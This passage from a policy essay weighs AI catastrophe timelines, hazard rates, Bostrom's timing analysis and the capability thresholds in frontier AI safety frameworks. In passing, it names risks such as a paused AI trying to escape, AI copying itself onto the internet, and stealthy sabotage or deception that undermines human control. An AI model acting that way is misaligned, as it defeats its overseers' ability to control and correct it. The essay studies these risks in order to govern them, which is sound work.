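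He applied the 5% threshold to the survey by Grace and colleagues, which he read as adding about 1.25 percentage points a year in the near future. That put the planning date at 2022. In an update written in late 2021, he admitted that some of the earliest predictions, for 2021 and 2022, had proved false. He moved the earliest date closer to 2025 and, to allow for uncertainty, settled on "before 2030".

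The missed date isn't much evidence against Turchin's method. An event with a 5% chance of happening by a certain date should fail to happen by then 19 times out of 20. But a planner who publicly warns about such dates will usually look foolish, and people may stop listening before the one warning that matters. Early dates can also have unwanted effects when governments do listen. Reviewers of the first version asked Turchin to remove his specific dates because they might encourage states to pursue the technology, and that version appeared in 2019 under a less alarming title. He restored the dates two years later because he thought states had already committed to pursuing it.

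A larger difficulty is that there is no natural earliest date. Turchin calculated from his reading of the survey that there was about a 0.003% chance of AGI arriving the next day. He thought even this was too high for such a danger, but conceded that little could be done about it and that rushed measures might damage slower, more useful work. Any threshold therefore has to balance the risk of acting too late against the damage that rushed measures might do.

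One can make that compromise directly, without choosing a threshold or using the median date. Suppose that each year's delay in starting a defence adds 1.25 percentage points to the chance of being unprepared, and that being unprepared would do 1,000 units of harm. A year's delay then does 12.5 units of harm on average. If starting a year earlier takes resources worth 5 units, people should start now. If being unprepared would do only 200 units of harm, the average harm from delay is 2.5 units, and they should wait.

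For a catastrophe as large as Turchin had in mind, the calculation nearly always favours starting cheap preparations at once. The case is much weaker for measures that are very expensive, or that would do harm if AI turned out to be far away. His bridge analogy therefore holds for stockpiling food, but less clearly for banning a technology.

Planning for early dates also makes the disagreement between forecasters matter less. The median dates from the AI safety leaders and the Forecasting Research Institute's experts are 17 years apart, but their 25% dates, 2030 and 2039, are only nine years apart. A large defensive programme might need most of the time available in either case.

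### Whether danger peaks in the middle

Turchin and Denkenberger expected the danger to be greatest between the first self-improving AI and the moment when AI gains global power. They thought it would fall after that because they considered a mature AI unlikely to halt. This reason is incomplete, because halting is only one of the disasters they placed at the mature level, which also includes the paperclip maximizer and the "evil AI".

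The claim makes more sense if we date a catastrophe by when people lose the power to prevent it. If a paperclip maximizer takes over in 2060 and kills everyone in 2070, the deaths occur in the mature stage, but by 2060 people could no longer prevent them. Dated this way, most disasters caused by a superintelligence's goals belong to the young stage. Only disasters that were still avoidable after the takeover, such as a breakdown, belong to the mature stage.

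The claim also needs a measure of danger, the hazard rate, which is the chance of catastrophe per unit of time, given that none has happened yet. Multiplying a constant hazard rate by the time spent in a stage gives the cumulative hazard, H. For a world that reaches the stage, the chance of catastrophe during it is 1 − e^(−H), where e is about 2.718. This chance is almost equal to H when H is small, but noticeably less than H when H is larger, because the final catastrophe can happen only once.

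The following example uses invented numbers, with cumulative hazards of 0.04, 0.30 and 0.05.

| Stage | Length | Hazard rate per year | Cumulative hazard | Chance that catastrophe happens in this stage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow AI | 40 years | 0.001 | 0.04 | 3.9% |
| Young AI | 2 years | 0.15 | 0.30 | 24.9% |
| Mature AI | 100 years | 0.0005 | 0.05 | 3.5% |

A hazard of 0.30 would by itself give a 25.9% chance of catastrophe, but the table shows 24.9% because 3.9% of worlds never reach the young stage. Similarly, only about 71% of worlds reach the mature stage. The total chance of catastrophe is 32.3%.

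Here the young stage has both the highest rate and most of the total risk, but a stage can have the highest rate without having most of the total risk. If the young stage lasted one month at the same rate, its cumulative hazard would be only 0.0125, less than a third of the hazard from narrow AI. That month would still be the most dangerous, but most catastrophes would happen before or after it. A government needs to know the rate to decide when to be most alert, but to divide its budget it needs to know the totals and how much each defence would reduce them.

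Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) gives some indirect evidence about when risks arrive. It reports experts' estimates of the chance of an AI-related catastrophe that kills more than 10% of the world's people within a five-year period. If AI matches or surpasses the best humans by 2030, the median estimates are 1% by 2030, 5% by 2050 and 10% by 2100. These imply an annual risk of roughly 0.2% until 2050 and 0.1% for the rest of the century. If progress is slow, the median estimates are 0.08%, 1% and 2%, which imply an annual risk of about 0.02% until 2030, 0.05% between 2030 and 2050, and 0.02% after that.

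Like Turchin and Denkenberger, the experts expected the danger to fall eventually, and in the slow scenario they expected it to peak in the middle. But the peak is low and wide. A 20-year period could include a few very dangerous months that don't show in the average, and nobody asked the panel about stages. Many of the experts' nearer-term worries also belong to the narrow AI level. When the institute asked about smaller disasters, those that kill at least 50 people or cost $100 billion, forecasters most often expected them to come from AI errors in critical infrastructure and from cyberattacks.

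The hazard rate could fall without anyone making AI safer. Suppose that half of all possible superintelligences would kill everyone in their first year and the other half never would. The chance of catastrophe is 50% in the first year and zero after that, even though no AI has changed, because people survive the first year only if their AI is harmless. The decline that Turchin and Denkenberger describe could partly have this cause. If so, the defences of the mature stage would not explain all of it.

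### When lengthening a stage helps

Whether to prolong a stage depends on how its risk changes over time. According to *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, Bostrom's *Superintelligence* distinguished state risks, which come from being in a certain state, from step risks, which come from moving between states. A state risk grows the longer the state lasts, as the risk of accidental nuclear war does while weapons are on alert. A step risk, such as the risk of dying in an operation, doesn't grow just because the step is delayed. The philosopher Toby Ord later called step risks "transition risks".

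In the invented figures above, the young stage is a state with a hazard of 0.15 a year. Halving its length would halve the stage's total hazard of 0.30 and reduce the overall chance of catastrophe from 32.3% to 21.3%. But if the 0.30 is mostly a step risk, from the chance that the first superintelligence has the wrong goals, shortening the stage won't reduce it. Hurried developers might even raise it to 0.40, which would increase the overall chance to 38.7%.

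Prolonging the narrow stage is a similar trade-off. Ten more years at a hazard of 0.001 per year would add 0.01 to the total. If researchers used those years to reduce the hazard of the young stage by a tenth, they would remove 0.03, and the delay would be worthwhile. If they learned nothing useful, the delay would only add risk. The main question about the proposal to delay superintelligence until 2040 is therefore whether the delay would remove more risk than it adds, which depends more on what people would do with the time than on how long the delay lasts.

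In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) analyses this trade-off and describes an earlier rule by Binder, under which people should delay launching a superintelligence as long as safety improves proportionally faster than background risk accumulates. Suppose the background risk of catastrophe is 1% a year, and each year of research cuts the risk of catastrophe from the launch by a tenth. If the launch risk is now 20%, waiting a year raises the chance of surviving both risks from 80% to 81.2% (0.99 × 0.82). If the launch risk is 5%, waiting lowers that chance from 95% to 94.5%. Under these assumptions, waiting a year improves the chance of survival only if the launch risk is above about 9%.

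Launching early can make sense when safety research is very slow, because waiting would gain little, or very fast, because the wait need not be long. The longest worthwhile delays come when research moves at an intermediate speed.

The result depends heavily on what counts as background risk. Bostrom considers only the interests of people now alive, so he includes their deaths from disease and old age. He assumes they have 40 years left on average, which means a risk of death of about 2.5% a year. At that rate, in the simple calculation above, waiting is worthwhile until the launch risk falls to about 20%. For someone who cares only about the survival of civilisation, and thinks the background risk to it is 0.1% a year, waiting is worthwhile until the launch risk falls to about 1%.

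Bostrom's full model supports even less delay, because it includes the benefits of success. If superintelligence gave people 1,400 more years of life instead of 40, launching it at once would lengthen their expected lives unless it had more than about a 97% chance of killing everyone. He leaves the interests of future generations to later work, but notes that they can justify very long delays. Häggström, in *Full speed ahead*, calls the case for acceleration abhorrent in present circumstances. A reader can accept Bostrom's arithmetic and still reject his policy, because the arithmetic leaves out people not yet born, who account for most of what is at stake in human extinction.

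In many of the cases he models, the best plan is to reach AGI quickly and then pause before deploying it fully, a policy he summarises as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". He expects safety research to go fastest just after AGI exists, because researchers can then test the real system. The best pause often lasts months or a few years.

Pausing an AI before full deployment would prolong roughly the period that Turchin and Denkenberger considered the most dangerous. The case for pausing is compatible with their view only if developers can keep the paused AI under control. If they can, most of the remaining danger lies in the step to full deployment, and the pause makes that step safer. But if the AI is trying to escape, a longer pause gives it more time to find a way.

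Bostrom recognises that the pause could have its own state risk, since AI close to AGI might spread the means to make biological weapons or set off a major war. He sees this as a reason to keep the pause short. Competition is another reason. If the next team were only seven days behind, as Turchin and Denkenberger estimated, a developer that paused alone for six months would lose its lead and leave the deployment decision to someone less cautious. A pause of that length requires either a large lead or an agreement that the other teams will honour.

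## Capability thresholds in current safety frameworks

A developer can prepare for a dangerous ability without knowing when it will arrive, provided it can recognise the ability and has safeguards ready. The leading AI companies have built their safety policies on this idea. Each policy names certain abilities and sets a capability threshold for each, which is a defined level at which the company has committed to stronger safeguards. The company then tests its models, and it must apply the safeguards if it concludes, from the results or its own judgement, that a model has reached the threshold or soon will.

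Turchin and Denkenberger also linked danger to capability, but that idea was already common when they wrote, so the similarity doesn't show that their paper influenced the companies.

### What the thresholds are

Anthropic's current *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), version 3.4, took effect on 8 July 2026. The second version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) dates from April 2025, and OpenAI was still applying the framework's levels in August 2026. Google DeepMind calls its thresholds "critical capability levels", and those below come from the September 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework.

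OpenAI defines two capability levels in each area. "High" capability could "amplify existing pathways to severe harm", while "Critical" capability could introduce unprecedented new pathways.

| Area | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology and chemistry | Significantly helps people with basic technical training to make and use catastrophic weapons; or replaces the rare experts needed to develop new ones | High: helps novices make known threats. Critical: helps an expert create a highly dangerous new one, or makes one without people | Helps people with low or medium resources enough to add severe expected harm |
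| Cyberattacks | No threshold | High: automates attacks on reasonably well-defended targets. Critical: finds and exploits unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without people | Helps attackers enough to add severe expected harm |
| AI research | Could replace all of the company's researchers at up to five times the cost; or AI doubles the pace of progress | High: equals giving every researcher a strong mid-career engineer as an assistant. Critical: a superhuman research agent, or a new generation of model in a fifth of the time it took in 2024 | Substantially accelerates AI progress; or fully automates any Google team that improves AI |
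| Loss of control | People rely on it heavily and give it sensitive access, and it could plausibly commit sabotage that makes a later catastrophe much more likely | Under study, no threshold | Could reason and act stealthily enough to undermine human control |
| Manipulation | No threshold | Dealt with in other policies | Can greatly change people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes settings |

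Some of these definitions are specific. Anthropic's threshold for new biological weapons is based on a hypothetical team that has millions of dollars and includes recent PhDs from leading universities. A model reaches the threshold if it lets this team do work that would otherwise require one of perhaps a few hundred specialists worldwide, and if the resulting weapon could do as much harm as COVID-19.

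The companies also set different thresholds for nominally the same danger. If AI tripled a company's rate of progress, the company would be past Anthropic's threshold for AI research but, allowing for different baselines, well short of OpenAI's Critical level.

### The duties attached to them

OpenAI requires adequate safeguards before release for models that reach its High capability level, and during development as well for models that reach its Critical level. According to the blog post *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a model with High biological capability must have protection against theft and, if outsiders can use it, against misuse, while a model with High capability in AI research needs only the protection against theft. When the framework came out, OpenAI had not specified what it would do about Critical capabilities.

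Anthropic already has most of the measures its framework requires against biological weapons, such as programs that screen conversations, restricted access, and rewards for people who find ways around the safeguards. Its safety plans for automated AI research are more ambitious. It intends to attempt unconventional security projects and to reach an "eyes on everything" state, in which it logs all critical AI development and uses AI to search the logs for suspicious behaviour by staff or AI systems.

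Anthropic separates these plans from its recommendations for the whole industry, which are stricter. For example, it recommends that a developer whose AI can automate research be able to argue convincingly that even the developer's chief executive could not misuse the models to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic does not promise to meet this standard unilaterally.

A government could use the 2018 scheme to see which catastrophes to expect from young AI, but the scheme attached no duties to any of its levels. With a threshold, a company at least makes a promise that outsiders can hold it to.

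### One ladder or several

Because each area has its own thresholds, a model can pass a threshold in one area but not in another. In August 2026, after a few days of tests on its unreleased model Astra, OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities. It announced this the next day in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). The conclusion was about hacking and didn't imply that Astra could replace OpenAI's researchers. On the 2018 timeline, Astra would have to go in a single row, and either row would be misleading. Separate thresholds also remove the need to guess whether disastrous hacking or self-improvement will come first.

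The frameworks only weakly cover two of the 2018 sublevels. The first is an AI that escapes into the internet, which has to copy itself and survive there. Anthropic's first policy had a threshold for this ability. In October 2024 Anthropic reduced it to a "checkpoint" that would prompt more testing, because it no longer thought the levels it had first considered required stronger safeguards. Its current policy has no separate threshold for the ability, and OpenAI studies it without setting one. The second sublevel is an AI that already controls the world. None of the three frameworks describes what to do about this, which is sensible because a company's policy would be useless by then.

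Anthropic's threshold for loss of control is the one least based on capability. It requires only "moderate" skill at acting independently and deceiving people, but also that people rely heavily on the system and give it extensive access. A company could therefore cross this threshold by giving an existing model more to do. This is the right way to treat dependence, which the 2018 paper tied too closely to intelligence.

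### Levels of AGI

*Levels of AGI* (2023), by Meredith Ringel Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind, rates AI performance as "emerging" (about as good as an unskilled person), "competent" (in the top 50% of skilled adults), "expert" (top 10%), "virtuoso" (top 1%) or "superhuman". It rates narrow and general systems separately, so a chess program could be "superhuman" while the chatbots of 2023 were only "emerging" as general systems.

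They also described five levels of autonomy, each with examples of the risks it brings.

| Role of the AI | What it does | Example risks |
|---|---|---|
| Tool | Automates small parts of a task that a person controls | People lose skills; established industries suffer disruption |
| Consultant | Takes on a substantial role when someone asks | Over-trust; radicalisation; targeted manipulation |
| Collaborator | Works with a person as an equal | People form one-sided relationships with it; society changes rapidly |
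| Expert | Leads the work, with human guidance | Mass unemployment; widespread loss of purpose |
| Agent | Works with full autonomy | Misalignment; concentration of power |

Each entry describes something that a way of working with AI makes more likely. None is an event that would end civilisation, and most could happen without killing anyone. People also have more control over a system's level of autonomy than over its stage of development, since nobody can decide to return a superintelligence to the narrow AI stage. Morris and colleagues wrote that better performance "unlocks" higher autonomy without making it desirable, so one remedy for the risks of an autonomous agent is to use the same model as a consultant.

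Autonomy is a poor guide to how much harm an AI system could cause. A model that only answers questions about engineering a virus might enable more damage than an autonomous agent that books flights. This is a good reason for safety frameworks to base thresholds on dangerous capabilities rather than on autonomy alone.

Later writers have used both parts of the proposal. Google DeepMind's 2025 safety plan based its target on the "virtuoso" level. In *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)*, Liu, Saxena and Asthana (2026) cite the levels as an example of using autonomy as a central measure of risk, but their own method uses the five user roles of Feng and colleagues. They rate an agent as high-risk, which calls for rigorous controls, if it is in the top role or scores "high" on any one of twelve other measures, such as whether people can undo its actions. They chose this rule so that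 averaging would not hide a single serious danger.

### A threshold met in advance

Anthropic's threshold for AI research can be met in two ways. The first is for its models to become able to replace all its research staff, which Anthropic does not think is close. The second, "dramatic acceleration", requires Anthropic to "observe or expect" progress at twice both the rate it would expect without much help from AI and the fastest sustained rate it has seen without such help. It must also be plausible that automation accounts for a large part of the doubling, so that continuing the trend would probably bring even greater acceleration.

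Doubling the overall rate of AI progress requires more than doubling the rate of algorithmic progress if computing power grows at its usual pace. In Anthropic's example, computing power and algorithmic efficiency each triple in a normal year, for a ninefold gain overall. Doubling that rate means making two years' progress in one, an 81-fold gain (9 × 9). If computing power still only triples, algorithms must become 27 times as efficient, which would normally take three years.

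Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, uses similar reasoning to estimate how much faster researchers would have to work for algorithms to improve two to three times as fast as before. Researchers also need computing for experiments. In a simple model where labour and experimental computing matter equally and the computing does not grow any faster, the speed-up in labour has to be the square of the speed-up in results, or four to nine times. Discoveries also become harder as researchers use up the easy ones, so she puts the present figure at about ten, with wide uncertainty. Anthropic's staff informally report about twelve. This gives her estimate only limited support, because METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, on an earlier Anthropic report, had already warned that people find it hard to give well-calibrated answers to such questions.

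Cotra works at METR but did not take part in its study of Anthropic. After reading its estimate that the company's progress had roughly doubled, she concluded on 6 November that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. Anthropic reached a similar conclusion in stages, which Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, traced through the documents it filed before selling shares to the public:

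- On 26 October, Anthropic warned investors that it might not identify a significant acceleration until after it had happened.
- On 2 November, it added that this had already occurred in the past, and that it "may imminently meet" the threshold.
- On 10 November, it said it had met the threshold, based on the models it expected and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from current models.

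A day before the last filing, Anthropic published a safety report on its new model, Claude Mythos 5.2. Anthropic did not think the model had met the threshold, though it was uncertain. This is compatible with the filing, which was about where Anthropic's research was heading rather than about a particular model.

The main advantage of a threshold that doesn't wait for the stage to begin is that a company can prepare earlier. This matters because, as Zinner explains, test scores show an acceleration only after the research behind it is finished. Suppose that progress doubles in January, the first models to benefit are ready in July, and it takes until October to be sure of the new trend. If the company then starts building better security, and this takes a year, the security will be ready 21 months after the acceleration began. In that time, AI will have made 42 months of progress at the old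 pace. A company that foresaw the acceleration a year ahead could have had the security ready when it began.

The disadvantage is that outsiders can't check what a company expects. Anthropic didn't say which future models it had in mind, how much acceleration it expected or when, and it had redacted the forecasts that METR saw. The policy also doesn't specify how probable a doubling must be before Anthropic "expects" it. Turchin wanted people to be ready by the date when dangerous AI had a 5% chance of arriving. A company that waited until a doubling was more likely than not could act much later than that and still follow its policy.

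It is also unclear how much the 10 November declaration changed. The policy's strongest commitments apply to "highly capable" models, meaning models that Anthropic concludes have crossed this threshold. If Anthropic has or will soon have such a model, and has clear evidence that no rival will soon match it, the company must delay development as needed until it can make a strong argument that the catastrophic risk is contained. But the declaration was about the pace of research and expected models, and Anthropic did not identify any model that had crossed the threshold. It said it was still evaluating the implications.

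### METR's criticism of the August report

Three months earlier, Anthropic had written in its published risk report that AI was significantly speeding up research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The unpublished version gave a central estimate just below two, according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026). Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but also thought it plausible that the true figure was above two. METR calculated from the unpublished report's figures that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97. It suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

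METR did not dispute that the immediate risk was low. It thought the mid-July models might have crossed the threshold, but Zinner notes that most of the researchers involved, at METR and Anthropic, leaned toward thinking the models had not. The disagreement was therefore mainly about what Anthropic had told the public.

The disagreement still mattered, because 1.97 is not meaningfully different from 2 when the measurement is this uncertain. If the estimate were equally likely to be too high or too low, with a standard error of 0.3, there would be a 46% chance that the true figure was above 2. Anthropic believed the estimate was probably too high, which would lower this chance somewhat. "Not yet by a factor of 2" accurately describes the central estimate, but a reader would take it to mean that the threshold was some way off. A company should publish its estimate and range as well as which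 side of the threshold it is on, so that readers can see how close it is.

### Are thresholds reliable enough to act on?

The tests are the weakest part of these frameworks. The blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) notes that Anthropic's best task-based tests of AI research had become too easy for its models, so passing them no longer showed much. In February 2026, Anthropic (2026) had already written that it was getting harder to rule out that a model had crossed an earlier version of the research threshold, and that doing so required more subjective judgement than it would like.

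Developers reply that they don't need certainty, because they can treat a threshold as crossed when they can't rule out that a model has crossed it, as OpenAI did with Astra. This is a sound rule for a severe danger. But if the tests stop distinguishing between models, every new model will count as having crossed the threshold, and developers will no longer be able to use it to tell which models need the most attention.

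Outsiders may also recognise a new level late, since they usually see only released models. Mowshowitz points out that the public models' scores could reflect a single jump followed by progress at the old rate. That explanation fails once Anthropic's internal models are included. Anthropic had estimated the acceleration at 1.5 times or more in one model's safety report and about 1.7 times in another's, before the latest internal models raised METR's estimate to 1.9. The policy partly addresses the delay by covering models that only staff use. If Anthropic decides that such a model poses significantly greater risks from sabotage or automated research than those it has already analysed in public, it must publish an analysis within 30 days. If the pace of progress has doubled, those 30 days bring as much progress as two months did before, so a deadline that is tolerable for a report would be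 slow in an emergency.

Companies can also rewrite the definitions. Anthropic introduced its threshold for AI research in October 2024, split it into two levels in March 2025, and now has only one. In April 2026 it clarified that "doubling" referred to progress in AI, not researchers' productivity. In July it added that the threshold would not be met if AI were only making up for a slowdown elsewhere. For example, suppose the pace of progress would have halved without AI, but AI keeps it at the old rate. Progress is then twice as fast as it would have been, but Anthropic would not count the threshold as crossed because progress isn't accelerating.

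The July change is reasonable if the aim is to detect the start of runaway self-improvement, which Anthropic admits has proved difficult to define. Anthropic publishes each version with a list of changes, so critics can see what it altered. The weakening of its commitments is a bigger concern. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by the AI policy research organisation GovAI, the first version committed Anthropic to pause if it could not put adequate protections in place before the next level. The February 2026 rewrite replaced this commitment with plans, public goals and the conditional promises about rivals.

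In its defence, Anthropic argues that if one careful company stops while others continue, the least careful will set the pace, and the world may be less safe. This is plausible, but every company can use the same argument, and if they all do, none will stop. OpenAI's framework likewise allows it to relax its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Anthropic concludes that the best solution is for third parties to decide whether developers' safety arguments are adequate. Governments have begun to move in this direction, and according to GovAI, company frameworks have served as a foundation for laws in California, New York and the European Union.

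Even a well-designed threshold only determines when a company should apply a safeguard. According to the same blog post on the August report, Anthropic had disclosed that a gap in its screening for chemical and biological weapons went unnoticed for eleven months. Anthropic had recognised the danger and accepted the duty to protect against it, but part of the protection was missing. This supports regular outside checks of safeguards as well as tests of models.

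Some dangers would not show up in a test of any one model. Slow displacement depends on how many employers replace workers, and a war between automated armies depends on how their systems interact. An attacker can also combine a strong model that refuses dangerous requests with a weaker one that does not. Anthropic's measure of pace tracks a whole company's research rather than one model, but it would not detect these problems either. Anthropic says its policy is not meant to cover every risk, and a single company could not prevent most of these. Governments could set their own thresholds for these risks, based on how society uses AI. One threshold might be based on the share of hospitals, power companies and food suppliers that could not operate for a week without AI.
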